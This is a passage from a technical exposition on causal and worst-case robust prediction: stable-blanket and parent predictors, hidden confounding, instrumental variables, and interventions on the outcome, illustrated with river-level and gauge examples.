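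For other objectives the order can reverse. In an example by Kühne and colleagues, the follower sets $X_1$ to 0 or 1, and $Y$ is then 1 with probability $1/2$ if $X_1 = 0$ and $1/3$ if $X_1 = 1$. The follower cannot intervene on the child $X_2 := X_1Y$, which equals $Y$ if $X_1 = 1$ and gives no information about $Y$ if $X_1 = 0$. The follower wants the average *squared* prediction to be low. Against the parent predictor, the follower chooses $X_1 = 1$, and the leader's risk is $2/9$. Against the stable-blanket predictor, which would have no error at $X_1 = 1$, the follower chooses $X_1 = 0$, and the leader's risk is $1/4$. The stable-blanket predictor is at least as accurate at either value of $X_1$, but its risk is higher because the follower responds to it by choosing the value at which $Y$ is harder to predict.

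### How much tampering it takes

Kühne and colleagues simulate the game on the five-covariate graph. The linear version has the assignments

$$Y := X_1 + 0.8X_2 + 0.4\,\varepsilon_Y, \quad X_3 := 1.2\,Y + 0.5\,\varepsilon_3, \quad X_4 := 1.4\,Y + 0.55X_2 + 0.2\,\varepsilon_4,$$

with standard Gaussian noises. The follower can add a shift of at most $b$ in either direction to $X_1$ and to $X_4$. A neural network chooses the shifts, with the aim of either maximising the leader's squared error or minimising the average prediction.

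The parent and stable-blanket predictors have constant risk at every $b$, and the stable blanket's is lower. The predictor that uses all covariates does well against weak interventions, but its risk rises sharply as $b$ grows. The assignments show how early the order changes. Here are the risks when someone shifts the open gauge $X_4$ by a constant:

| Covariates used | No shift | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 |
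|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Stable blanket | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| All | 0.016 | 0.099 | 0.35 |

The open gauge is very precise, so using it cuts the risk to a tenth of the parent predictor's. But a shift of 0.45, about a seventh of the standard deviation of $X_4$, raises that risk above the stable blanket's. The follower in the simulation can raise the risk further, because the shift may also depend on $Y$.

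In the nonlinear version, the leader must learn the predictors by training neural networks on 50,000 observations. The predictors rank in the same order, but the curves for the parents and the stable blanket are no longer flat. For the parents, the whole increase between $b = 0.25$ and $b = 1$ is estimation error, because the follower moves the covariates to where the fitted function is inaccurate. For the stable blanket, about 80% of the increase is a real rise in risk. The follower usually lowers $X_1$, which moves $Y$ into a range where $X_3$ is less informative. With more training data, both curves become flatter, but the predictor that uses all covariates stays sensitive to tampering.

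### Worst-case optimality among all predictors

A leader often doesn't know what followers want. Whatever it is, the leader's risk cannot exceed the worst-case risk over all the interventions that are open to them, so a minimax predictor offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on their objectives. The simulation shows that $f_{SB}$ is not always minimax, since with a small enough $b$ it is better to use the open gauge. Theorem 5 of Kühne and colleagues states that $f_{SB}$ is minimax among all predictors, including those that use forbidden descendants, if either of two assumptions holds:

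- **A1.** Every environment in the intervention class has a partner, also in the class, in which the stable blanket has the same distribution but the forbidden descendants add no information about $Y$ to that in the other covariates.
- **A2.** For every environment, the class also contains the one in which independent noise replaces all the children of $Y$ that people can intervene on, and everything else stays as it was. In addition, if a child of $Y$ lies downstream of one of these children, people must be able to intervene on it too.

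A2 implies A1 and is easier to check. Kühne and colleagues consider A2 plausible, for example, if $Y$ is a health outcome whose children are sensor readings and questionnaires that patients fill in, as long as manipulating one doesn't affect the others.

The proof is the shuffling argument again, with the partner environment in place of the shuffled copy.

In the example with two gauges, offsets make the old gauge useless only in the limit. As before, that is enough to make 0.5 the lowest risk that any predictor can guarantee.

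The 2018 theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues cannot show this, because its class changes with the chosen set. The class for $\{X_1\}$ includes worlds in which the sealed gauge is broken, and the best guarantee is 1, while the class for $\{X_1, X_3\}$ excludes those worlds, and the best guarantee is 0.5. Theorem 5 instead compares all predictors on a single class.

The class also has to include disturbances that affect the covariates separately. Suppose, following another example by Kühne and colleagues, that $Y$ is pure noise with variance 1. A gauge reads $G := Y + \delta + e_1$, where $\delta$ is how far the ground has moved, and a surveyor's mark next to it reads $B := \delta + e_2$. The stable blanket is empty, so $f_{SB}$ always predicts 0 and has risk 1. The predictor $(G - B)/3$ has risk $2/3$ for every $\delta$, because the movement cancels in the difference. It is therefore the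 better choice if the gauge and the mark always move together. But if the gauge can also fail alone and produce independent noise, the risk of $(G - B)/3$ rises to $1 + (2 + \delta^2)/9$, and predicting 0 is minimax.

### An untouched child downstream of a tampered one

Kühne and colleagues show that the theorem can fail without the graphical condition in A2. We can illustrate their example, in which all variables are binary, with a flood sensor. Let $Y$ be 1 if the valley floods and 0 if not, each with probability $1/2$. The sensor's reading $R$ always equals $Y$ in normal mode ($M = 0$), but is wrong with probability $p < 1/2$ in power-saving mode ($M = 1$). A flood can affect the mode. Interventions can change how the mode depends on $Y$ in any way, but they cannot change how the sensor works in a given mode.

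The reading and the mode are both children of $Y$. Nobody intervenes on the reading, but it lies downstream of the mode, which people can intervene on, so both are forbidden descendants. The stable blanket is empty, and its predictor always gives a flood probability of $1/2$. Its Brier risk, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, is $1/4$.

Now consider a predictor that trusts the reading as far as the mode allows. In normal mode it predicts $R$. In power-saving mode it predicts $1-p$ if $R = 1$ and $p$ if $R = 0$. It makes no error in normal mode. In power-saving mode it is off by $p$ when the reading is right and by $1-p$ when it is wrong, so its risk there is

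$$(1-p)\,p^2 + p\,(1-p)^2 = p(1-p).$$

Its overall risk is $\Pr(M=1)\,p(1-p)$, which is at most $p(1-p)$ and therefore below $1/4$ in every environment. With $p = 0.1$ it is at most 0.09.

The predictor is stable even though no informative set of covariates is invariant, because the probability of a *reading* given the flood and the mode stays the same across environments. The probability of a flood given the reading and the mode does change, since an intervention can turn the mode itself into a sign of flooding. But the predictor uses the mode only to judge how reliable the reading is. In a given mode, it also has the same risk on flood days as on dry days, so linking the mode to flooding does not by itself raise the risk. A1 fails because interventions can make the sensor less accurate but never useless.

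For regression with squared error, Kühne and colleagues prove that for every graph that violates the condition, there is a model in which another predictor has lower error than $f_{SB}$ in every environment. Not every model with such a graph has a better predictor. For instance, if the parents determine $Y$ exactly, $f_{SB}$ has no error.

### Using less of the stable information

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, study predictors like the one for the flood sensor. They divide the covariates into mutable ones, whose assignments can change, and stable ones, whose assignments cannot. For a subset $S'$ of the stable covariates they define

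$$f_{S'}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid x_{S'},\, do(x_M)\big].$$

This is the average of $Y$ among cases with the observed values of $S'$, if an outside intervention had set the mutable covariates $X_M$ to their observed values. The $do$ operator removes any information about $Y$ that the mutable covariates carry only because $Y$ affects them.

Using all the stable covariates is the intuitive choice, and it is minimax among these predictors under the same graph condition as in A2 (Theorem 4.1 of Liu and colleagues). The $do$ then drops out of the formula, and the predictor is the regression on the stable blanket. If the condition fails, using all the stable information can be worse in the worst case than using none of it. Liu and colleagues prove this in Claim 4.6, on the graph of the flood sensor with an outcome that occurs once in a thousand cases.

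Kühne and colleagues give a version with rounder numbers. A river falls, stays level or rises with equal probability, and $Y$ is $-1$, 0 or 1 accordingly. A sensor has a switch $M$, which people can tamper with. When the sensor is on, its reading is $R = 0$ if the river has fallen and $R = 1$ otherwise. When it is off, the reading is a coin flip. The predictor that uses the stable information predicts $-1$ if the sensor is on and reads 0, $0.5$ if it is on and reads 1, and 0 if it is off. The predictor that uses none of this information always predicts 0 and has risk $2/3$.

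Suppose someone turns the sensor on only when the river stays level. On those days the first predictor says 0.5 instead of 0, with squared error 0.25. On all other days the sensor is off, and the squared error is 1. The risk is

$$\tfrac13 \cdot 0.25 + \tfrac23 \cdot 1 = 0.75,$$

which is more than $2/3$. The sensor is on exactly when it does harm and off whenever it could have helped. In the training environment, where it is usually on when the river rises or falls, the same predictor has a risk of only 0.25, so a comparison on training data would favour it.

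This example has the same graph as the flood sensor but leads to the opposite conclusion, because tampering can make this sensor useless by turning it off. A1 therefore holds, and always predicting 0 is minimax among all predictors. The same would be true for the flood sensor at $p = 1/2$, where power-saving mode amounts to a coin flip and the bound $p(1-p)$ reaches $1/4$. So when the graphical condition fails, the graph alone doesn't determine whether to use the stable information, because that also depends on how much of it remains under the worst tampering.

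Liu and colleagues propose to calculate this. Their Theorem 4.8 shows that the worst case for each $f_{S'}$ occurs when the mutable covariates are deterministic functions of their parents, as in "on only when the river stays level". This is because the risk is an average over the values a mutable covariate can take, and an average is largest when all the probability is on the worst value. One can therefore find each subset's worst case by searching over such functions, then choose the subset with the lowest worst-case risk. This finds the best of the predictors $f_{S'}$, which need not be the best of all predictors.

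On simulated data where the graphical condition fails, the method's largest mean squared error over the test environments was 1.08, compared with 1.10 for a method that chooses between the same kind of predictors by validation error, and 2.33 for one that uses only the parents. In this simulation, using stable information beyond the parents reduced the error much more than choosing exactly the right part of that information.

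## Does the result survive hidden confounding?

So far, the regression of $Y$ on its parents has equaled the causal function, meaning the function in the assignment of $Y$. Under hidden confounding the two differ, and the parent regression is no longer guaranteed to be worst-case optimal. The causal function still has this guarantee for suitable intervention classes, but an analyst can no longer find it by regression alone.

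Take again the warm spells that bring rain and also melt snow upstream. Let $H$ be the warmth, which nobody records, $X$ the rainfall and $Y$ the river level:

$$X := H + e_X, \qquad Y := bX + H + e_Y,$$

where $H$, $e_X$ and $e_Y$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The coefficient $b$ is the amount by which a unit of rain raises the river. The regression of $Y$ on $X$ has the slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{2b+1}{2} = b + \tfrac12.$$

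On average, a unit of extra rain comes with half a unit of extra warmth, so the regression coefficient on rain also includes the effect of the meltwater associated with it. This improves forecasts in this valley. The regression's error is $0.5H + e_Y - 0.5e_X$, with risk 1.5, while the causal function $bX$ has error $H + e_Y$ and risk 2.

We now apply both predictors in a coastal valley, where rain comes off the sea regardless of warm spells, so rainfall is independent of $H$. Its variance is $v$. The causal function still has risk 2, but the regression still adds meltwater that rainfall no longer predicts, so its risk is $2 + v/4$.

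The theorem about invariant sets still holds, but it doesn't cover this change. The mean river level after rainfall $x$ is $(b+\tfrac12)x$ in the first valley (if the noises are Gaussian) and $bx$ in the second. So the parents are not an invariant set, and the coastal valley lies outside the class of distributions over which the regression is minimax.

### The cross term

Christiansen and colleagues write the outcome as $Y := f(X) + \xi$, where $f$ is the causal function and $\xi$ collects the noise of $Y$ and the effect of the hidden variables. It has mean zero, but it can correlate with $X$. Interventions may change how $X$ arises, but not $f$, the hidden variables or the noise of $Y$. The earlier decomposition of the risk then holds with $f$ in place of the regression on an invariant set. Under intervention $i$, a predictor $\hat f$ has the risk

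$$R_i(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}[\xi^2] + \mathbb{E}_i\big[(f-\hat f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[\xi\,(f-\hat f)\big],$$

where $f$ and $\hat f$ are evaluated at $X$. The first term, the risk of the causal function, is the same under every intervention. The last, the cross term, exists only because of confounding.

In the example, a predictor with slope $b+t$ has risk

$$2 + t^2\,\mathbb{E}_i[X^2] - 2t\,\mathbb{E}_i[X\xi].$$

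For the regression, $t = \tfrac12$. Its risk depends on what happens to the rain:

| Assignment of rainfall | $\mathbb{E}_i[X^2]$ | $\mathbb{E}_i[X\xi]$ | Risk of regression | Risk of causal function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $H + e_X$ (training) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| $H + e_X + s$, with $s$ of variance 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $H + e_X + s$, with $s$ of variance 8 | 10 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| independent noise of variance 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |
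| $-H + e_X$ | 2 | $-1$ | 3.5 | 2 |

In the last two rows, rainfall has the same mean and variance as in training, and if the noises are Gaussian, it also has the same distribution. Somebody who monitored only rainfall would notice no change, but the regression's risk rises to 2.5 if warm spells no longer bring rain and to 3.5 if they bring drought.

The same framework covers the faulty gauge of the running example, although that example has no apparent confounder. Christiansen and colleagues point out that the noise of $Y$ can be relabelled as a hidden variable. With $H := e_Y$, the river is $Y := X_1 + H$ and the gauge reading is $X_2 := X_1 + H + e_2$. The gauge is now a covariate that does not affect $Y$ but shares a hidden cause with it. This model and the original give the same distributions of rain, river and gauge, both before and after someone moves the gauge, so predicting $Y$ under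 such interventions is the same problem whether the gauge is an effect of $Y$ or a non-cause confounded with it.

### One confounding-removing intervention is enough

Christiansen and colleagues call an intervention confounding-removing if it makes the covariates independent of the hidden variables. The move to the coastal valley and a jammed gauge are both examples. By their Proposition 3.1, if the class contains one such intervention, the causal function is minimax, as it was without confounding.

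For the proof, let $i_0$ be the confounding-removing intervention. Under $i_0$ the covariates are independent of $\xi$, because they are independent both of the hidden variables and of the noise of $Y$. The cross term is then a product of two means, one of which is $\mathbb{E}[\xi] = 0$, so it vanishes. For every predictor $\hat f$,

$$\sup_{i\in\mathcal I} R_i(\hat f) \;\ge\; R_{i_0}(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}[\xi^2] + \mathbb{E}_{i_0}\big[(f-\hat f)^2\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\xi^2].$$

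The causal function has risk $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$ under every intervention in the class, so its worst-case risk equals this lower bound. ∎

The proof requires neither linearity nor strong interventions. Unbounded shifts are therefore sufficient for the causal function to be minimax but not necessary.

The proposition doesn't quantify the causal function's gain, though, and the gain can be negligible. For example, suppose the class contains only the training distribution and that of a very dry coastal valley, where rainfall is independent of $H$ and has variance 0.01. The causal function is minimax with worst-case risk 2. The regression has worst-case risk 2.0025, but its risk in the training valley is only 1.5. Few people would accept 0.5 more risk in the training valley to reduce risk by 0.0025 in the other. The causal function is worth choosing only if rainfall in the second valley varies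 enough for the regression's false slope to add substantial risk.

### Shifts that leave the confounding in place

Many disturbances don't remove confounding. If a wet year adds some amount $s$ to the usual rainfall, warm spells still bring rain. Christiansen and colleagues call an intervention confounding-preserving if the hidden variables enter the new assignment of $X$ only through the same term as in the old one. Shift interventions, like the wet year, are the standard case. Replacing $X$ with fresh independent noise is both confounding-removing and confounding-preserving. Some interventions are neither, such as a change that makes warm spells bring twice as much rain.

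If all interventions preserve the confounding, the causal function is generally not minimax, because rain remains a sign of meltwater. Suppose the shift $s$ is independent of everything else, with mean 0 and variance at most 8. A predictor with slope $b+t$ then has worst-case risk $2 + 10t^2 - 2t$, which is smallest at $t = 0.1$. The worst-case risk is 1.9 at this slope, compared with 2 for the causal function and 3.5 for the regression. If the variance bound is $m$ instead of 8, the best slope is $b + 1/(2+m)$ and its worst-case risk is $2 - 1/(2+m)$, so the causal function becomes optimal only as $m \to \infty$.

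Proposition 3.2 of Christiansen and colleagues gives the general version for linear models. Let $\lambda_{\min}$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}_i[XX^\top]$, which is the smallest mean square of the covariates along any direction. If the class contains interventions with arbitrarily large $\lambda_{\min}$, the causal function is the unique minimax predictor among linear functions.

A direct proof is short. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the causal coefficients and those of another linear predictor, let $\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$, and let $D_i^2 = \mathbb{E}_i[(\delta^\top X)^2]$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the cross term is at least $-2\sigma D_i$, so

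$$R_i \;\ge\; \sigma^2 + D_i^2 - 2\sigma D_i = (D_i - \sigma)^2, \qquad D_i^2 \ge \lambda_{\min}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

Confounding can thus lower the risk only in proportion to $D_i$, while the price of departing from the causal function grows with its square. Unless $\delta = 0$, the risk has no upper limit. The causal function's risk is $\sigma^2$ throughout. ∎

This recovers Bühlmann's result that the worst-case solution equals the causal parameter, without assuming that the noise of $Y$ is independent of the parents.

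### Shifts that reach only some directions

The eigenvalue condition fails if the covariates can shift without limit in some directions but not in others. *Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. In its model, an external variable $Z$ shifts the covariates linearly, possibly along fewer directions than there are covariates.

To adapt one of their examples to the river, let $X_1$ be the rainfall in our valley and $X_2$ the rainfall in the next one:

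$$X_1 := Z + V_1, \qquad X_2 := Z + V_2, \qquad Y := X_1 + V_1 + e_Y.$$

Here $Z$ is regional weather, which can change by any amount and raises both rainfalls equally. $V_1$ and $V_2$ are local rain, and the local rain in our valley comes with warmth that melts a matching amount of snow. $V_1$, $V_2$ and $e_Y$ are independent with variance 1. The causal function is $X_1$, and its risk is 2.

The predictor $1.5X_1 - 0.5X_2$ has risk 1.5 for every $Z$. The regional weather cancels in the difference $X_1 - X_2 = V_1 - V_2$, and half of this difference is the best linear estimate of $V_1$, and therefore of the meltwater. If it rained more here than next door, the extra rain was probably local and the snow is probably melting. This inference holds under any regional change, but the causal function doesn't use it. The causal function is therefore not minimax here, even though the shifts are unbounded.

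The boosted control function of Gnecco and colleagues generalises this correction. It is the causal function plus the best prediction of the hidden part of $Y$ from the combinations of covariates that $Z$ cannot move. They prove that it is minimax, including for nonlinear $f$, if the shifts in $Z$ are strong enough to make all other information about the hidden part useless and the training data determine the values of the candidate functions wherever the shifts can take the covariates. If $Z$ can move the covariates in every direction, the added term vanishes and the predictor is the causal function. In their simulations with ten covariates, the estimated boosted control function predicted better than the true causal function, and the gap narrowed as the shifts moved the covariates in more directions.

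### Recovering the causal function with instruments

An analyst can't recover the causal function by collecting more of the same data. As the number of recorded days grows, the regression slope converges to $b + \tfrac12$, and the analyst can't tell from the records that meltwater contributes the $\tfrac12$.

The main remedy is an instrumental variable, or instrument. Suppose a weather agency seeds clouds on days that it picks by lot, and let $A$ record the seeding. Rainfall is now $X := A + H + e_X$ and the river responds as before. Because $A$ is independent of $H$ and $e_Y$,

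$$\mathrm{Cov}(A, Y) = b\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, X), \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(A,X)}.$$

If $b = 1$ and seeded days average 0.4 more rain than unseeded ones, the river averages 0.4 higher on seeded days. The original regression slope of 1.5 would have given a difference of 0.6. Some of the variation in rainfall comes from the lottery and is unrelated to warmth, and the ratio uses only that part.

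An instrument has to affect $X$, be independent of the hidden variables, and affect $Y$ only through $X$. The analyst can check the first requirement in the data. The second fails if the agency prefers to seed on warm days, and the third fails if a dam operator lowers the river whenever planes go up. With a single instrument and a linear model, the analyst cannot detect either failure from the recorded data. More generally, Jakobsen (2021) states in *Causality and Generalizability* that inferring causal effects from observational data always requires some unfalsifiable causal assumptions.

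With several covariates, identifying the causal function requires the matrix $\mathbb{E}[AX^\top]$ to have rank equal to the number of covariates, so there must be at least as many instruments as covariates. The two-valley example has only one instrument, $Z$, for two rainfalls. Gnecco and colleagues show that the data then cannot distinguish the causal function $X_1$ from $2X_1 - X_2$. But adding the appropriate correction to either function gives the same predictor, $1.5X_1 - 0.5X_2$. The minimax predictor for regional shifts can therefore be identifiable when the causal function is not.

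Two-stage least squares, the standard linear method, first regresses $X$ on the instruments and then regresses $Y$ on the fitted values. Its estimates become unstable when the instruments barely affect $X$, because it then divides by a number close to zero. K-class estimators, a family from econometrics, reduce this problem by mixing the two-stage objective with the ordinary regression objective. PULSE, which Jakobsen developed with Jonas Peters, uses the data to choose the mixture so that the prediction errors just pass a test of whether they are uncorrelated with the instruments. In Jakobsen's simulations, PULSE had a lower mean squared error than competing estimators in some settings with weak instruments.

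For nonlinear $f$ there are two main approaches, which Gnecco and colleagues compare. Nonparametric instrumental-variable methods look for a function that satisfies $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A] = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid A]$. The control function approach computes the part of $X$ that the instrument does not explain, $V = X - \mathbb{E}[X \mid A]$, and includes it in the regression:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, V] = f(X) + \gamma(V).$$

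In the seeding example, $V = H + e_X$, and $\gamma(V) = V/2$ if the noises are Gaussian. This term accounts for the meltwater, so the slope on $X$ stays at $b$. The second approach has the practical advantage that ordinary regression methods, including tree-based ones, can estimate it.

Prediction can also require less of an instrument than causal inference does. Suppose the dam operator's response to seeding adds $cA$ to the river level. The ratio of covariances then gives $b + c$, which is not the effect of rain on the river level. But if we expect only the amount of seeding to change, and the operator keeps responding the same way, $b + c$ is the slope whose risk stays constant. Gnecco and colleagues allow such direct effects under a condition that holds automatically here.

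### What recent work adds

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine what is possible with fewer or weaker instruments. *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* (2025) estimates the whole distribution of $Y$ under an intervention, not just its mean, which helps with losses other than squared error. For one class of models, and under assumptions about how the noise enters, it identifies the mean effects of several continuous covariates from a single binary instrument, where two-stage least squares often fails. *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (2026) seeks prediction sets that are valid for every distribution compatible with an instrumental-variable model. In its setting, some outcomes are missing, and even knowing the distribution of the observed data exactly only partially determines the distribution of the missing outcomes.

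An environment label can serve as an instrument if the environments differ in $X$ but not in the hidden variables. *Outstrumental Variable Regression* (2026) allows the hidden confounders to differ too, but assumes that the effect of $X$ on $Y$ is linear with the same slope in every environment, and that the environments overlap in their values of $X$.

*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) addresses the case with no instrument. It shows that, in a linear model with additive shifts, the training data identify the causal coefficients only along directions in which the training environments shifted the covariates. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang assume a bound on the size of the coefficients and look for the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over all models that fit the data. If large shifts can occur in new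 directions, that predictor gives those directions no weight. In the valley without seeding, this would mean ignoring the rain and always forecasting the average level. Neither the regression nor a guess at the causal function offers as good a guarantee, because the true slope could be positive or negative.

*Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026) also minimises a worst-case loss. Unobserved confounding leaves the weights that would correct its data unknown, so it takes the worst case over a set of weights that limited confounding could produce. The guarantee therefore depends on the confounding staying within the assumed limit.

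### When the hidden variable itself shifts

All the guarantees for the causal function assume that the hidden variables keep their distribution. Suppose instead that the climate warms and $H$ has mean $\mu$ instead of 0. The causal function doesn't account for the extra meltwater, so its risk is $2 + \mu^2$. The regression accounts for half of it through the extra rain, so its risk is $1.5 + \mu^2/4$. At $\mu = 3$ the risks are 11 and 3.75, so the regression is much better. If $\mu$ can be arbitrarily large, the only linear predictor in $X$ with bounded risk has slope $b + 1$. Its error is $e_Y - e_X$, which doesn't contain $H$, so its risk is 2 for every $\mu$.

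*When Shift Happens* (2025) studies shifts of this kind. In its illustration, $Y$ rises with $X$ in every environment, but a regression on the pooled data slopes downwards because the mean of the hidden variable differs between environments. Invariant risk minimisation and two other methods designed for changing environments fail in a similar way. The paper proposes letting the prediction depend on the environment through summary statistics of $X$, such as its mean and quantiles. In the warming valley, the mean rainfall equals $\mu$, so adding $\mu/2$ to the regression's forecast restores its risk of 1.5. This correction requires a batch of rainfall records from the new climate and the assumption that only warmth has changed, since a wetter sea wind would raise mean rainfall without melting any snow.

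The best slope in the river example is thus $b$ for unlimited shifts in rain, $b + 1$ for unlimited shifts in warmth and $b + \tfrac12$ for no shifts. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, offer a way to find the appropriate slope without knowing which case applies. They take two environments and subtract their second moments. With one covariate, the limit of their method as it guards against ever larger changes is

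$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_2[XY] - \mathbb{E}_1[XY]}{\mathbb{E}_2[X^2] - \mathbb{E}_1[X^2]}.$$

This ratio is $b$ if the second environment differs from the first by a random shift in rain, and $b + 1$ if it differs by a shift in warmth. In each case, the ratio is the slope that is robust to larger shifts of the kind already seen. With several covariates, the limit is unique only if the two environments differ in all covariate directions.

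Berarducci and colleagues therefore treat robustness and causality as separate goals. One of their conditions for interpreting the limit causally, in the notation above, is that $\mathbb{E}[X\xi]$ is the same in both environments. A shift in rain satisfies this condition, but a shift in warmth does not, because warmth also affects the river through a path that doesn't involve rain. To someone who observes only $X$ and $Y$, a change in $H$ looks like an intervention on the outcome.

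## What if the outcome itself is intervened on?

The guarantees for the parents and for the causal function assume that nobody changes the assignment of $Y$. Suppose that a reservoir upstream starts to release an amount of water $u$ that nobody records:

$$Y := X_1 + e_Y + u, \qquad X_2 := Y + e_2.$$

Let $u$ be independent of the noises, with second moment $\mathbb{E}[u^2] = d$. The parent predictor $X_1$ now has error $e_Y + u$ and risk $1 + d$, which is unbounded if $d$ is. The gauge measures the river regardless of where the water comes from, so using its reading as the prediction, $\hat Y = X_2$, gives error $-e_2$ and risk 1 for every $d$.

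A mixture of the two does better for any finite $d$. The predictor $(1-c)X_1 + cX_2$ has error $(1-c)(e_Y + u) - c\,e_2$, so its risk is

$$(1-c)^2(1+d) + c^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c = \frac{1+d}{2+d}, \qquad \text{with risk } \frac{1+d}{2+d}.$$

| $d$ | Risk of $X_1$ | Risk of $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ | Risk of $X_2$ | Best $c$ | Its risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
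| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 9 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 98 | 99 | 25 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

As $d$ grows, all the weight moves to the gauge. If $u$ and the noises are Gaussian, no function of $X_1$ and $X_2$ has a risk below $(1+d)/(2+d)$, so with unlimited releases no predictor can guarantee a risk below 1. The minimax predictor is therefore $X_2$, which uses only the effect.

This result mirrors the one for a faulty gauge. Rainfall and the gauge are both noisy measurements of the river, rainfall with error $e_Y$ and the gauge with error $e_2$. An offset in the gauge shifts the gauge's error, and a release of water shifts rainfall's. In both cases, the worst-case optimal predictor drops the measurement whose error can grow without limit.

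### When the outcome and its effect can both shift

Now let the gauge be off by $s$ as well. A linear predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ has the error

$$(1-a-b)X_1 + (1-b)(e_Y + u) - b(e_2 + s).$$

Removing $u$ requires $b = 1$ and removing $s$ requires $b = 0$, so every linear predictor has infinite worst-case risk. Nonlinear predictors do too, because if $u$ and $s$ are independent Gaussians with variance $d$, the lowest risk any function of the covariates can achieve is $(1+d)/2$, which grows without limit as $d$ increases.

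If the gauge reads far higher than we would expect from the rain, either the river is high or the gauge is wrong, and we cannot tell which from the covariates. *Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (2020) gives an example in which the only covariate is an effect of the outcome, $X := 2Y + \text{noise}$, and the average of $X has moved from 0 to 3. The intervention may have shifted only $Y$, by 1.5, shifted both $Y$ and $X$ directly by 1, or shifted only $X$, by 3. The average outcome is then 1.5, 1 or 0, respectively, but $X$ has the same distribution in all three cases, so more covariate data wouldn't help us distinguish them.

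An effect that nobody can tamper with does help. Using the sealed gauge's reading, $X_3 := Y + e_3$, as the forecast has risk 1 whatever happens to the river and to the old gauge. Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, assume in general that $Y$ has at least one child of the kind the stable blanket keeps. But the regression on the stable blanket is no longer safe. It gives rainfall and the sealed gauge equal weight, so its error includes half of every release.

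### Which shifts reach the residual

In a linear model with fixed coefficients, the residual $Y - \hat Y$ is a weighted sum of noises and shifts. A large enough shift can make the risk arbitrarily large unless its weight is zero, in which case it has no effect. The residual of the parent predictor is the noise of $Y$ plus any shift added to the assignment of $Y$. The parent predictor is therefore robust to shifts of the covariates, but shifts of $Y$ can make its risk arbitrarily large.

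Bühlmann gives a version of this condition that doesn't involve parents. Suppose an observed anchor variable, such as an environment label, generates the shifts in the training data. Then a linear predictor's residual has the same distribution under shifts of any size in the same directions exactly when the residual is uncorrelated with the anchor variable.

This kind of robustness doesn't require an invariant set. With the reservoir operating, the distribution of the river level changes with $d$ whether we condition on the rain, the gauge, both or neither. For example, a high reading is stronger evidence of a high river if large releases are common. Bühlmann notes that when environments act directly on $Y$, typically no set of covariates is invariant, so a search for causes through invariant sets finds none, given enough data. Yet $Y - X_2$ keeps its distribution, because the distribution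 of the effect (the gauge reading) given the outcome (the river level) stays the same.

### A new average level

The simplest intervention on $Y$ adds the same amount every day. Someone who knows the amount can add it to the forecast, which brings the parent predictor's risk back to 1. If the amount is unknown, the new covariates may contain evidence about it, but that evidence can be misleading.

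*Domain adaptation under structural causal models* has an example in which $Y$ has variance 0.2, no observed causes and two effects, one that rises with $Y$ and one that falls. Between training and test, the mean of $Y$ drops from 1 to $-1$, and a separate shift of $-2$ is added to each effect. The causal predictor has no covariates and always predicts 0, so its test risk is 1.2. The regression on both effects, fitted to the training data, has a test risk of 0.2. It uses the difference between the effects, in which the added shifts cancel.

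A third method, a simple form of domain-invariant projection, does much worse, with a test risk of 4.07. It looks for a predictor whose average prediction is the same on the training and test covariates. In this example it relies entirely on the second effect, because that effect's distribution hasn't changed. The distribution is the same only because a shift in the effect itself happens to offset the drop in $Y$. The method therefore still predicts an average of 1 when the average is $-1$, which adds $2^2 = 4$ to the risk. If the outcome can be intervened on, a covariate whose distribution stays the same may not be a reliable predictor.

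### A hidden cause that shifts

An unobserved cause that affects only $Y$, such as the reservoir, is part of the noise of $Y$, so a shift in it is the same as a shift in $Y$. If the hidden cause also affects a covariate, that covariate can reveal the shift, which is why ordinary regression did better than the causal function in the warming valley. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019) give an example with a shifted hidden variable where the true causal coefficient does worse than both ordinary regression and their own method (which allows shifts of $Y$ too), however strong the shift is.

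The useful covariate need not be a cause or an effect of $Y$. Suppose the meltwater is $H$, and a thermometer on the mountain reads $T$:

$$Y := X_1 + H + e_Y, \qquad T := H + e_T,$$

where all noises have variance 1 and $H$ has variance 1 and mean $\mu$. The parent predictor $X_1$ has risk $2 + \mu^2$. The predictor $X_1 + T$ has error $e_Y - e_T$ and risk 2 for every $\mu$. Nobody changes the river by warming the thermometer, so a rule that admits only causes would leave it out, and with it the only protection against a warmer climate.

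### Coefficients that change

An intervention can also change how strongly $Y$ responds to its parents. Suppose a town paves over its fields, so that more of the rain runs into the river:

$$Y := \theta X_1 + e_Y,$$

with $\theta$ no longer equal to 1. The parent predictor $X_1$ now has risk $1 + (\theta - 1)^2\,\mathbb{E}[X_1^2]$. Unlike the harm from a shift of $Y$, this harm depends on the weather, so a wetter climate makes it worse. Changes in $X_1$ are harmless to the parent predictor only as long as its coefficient is right. The gauge still has risk 1 for every $\theta$.

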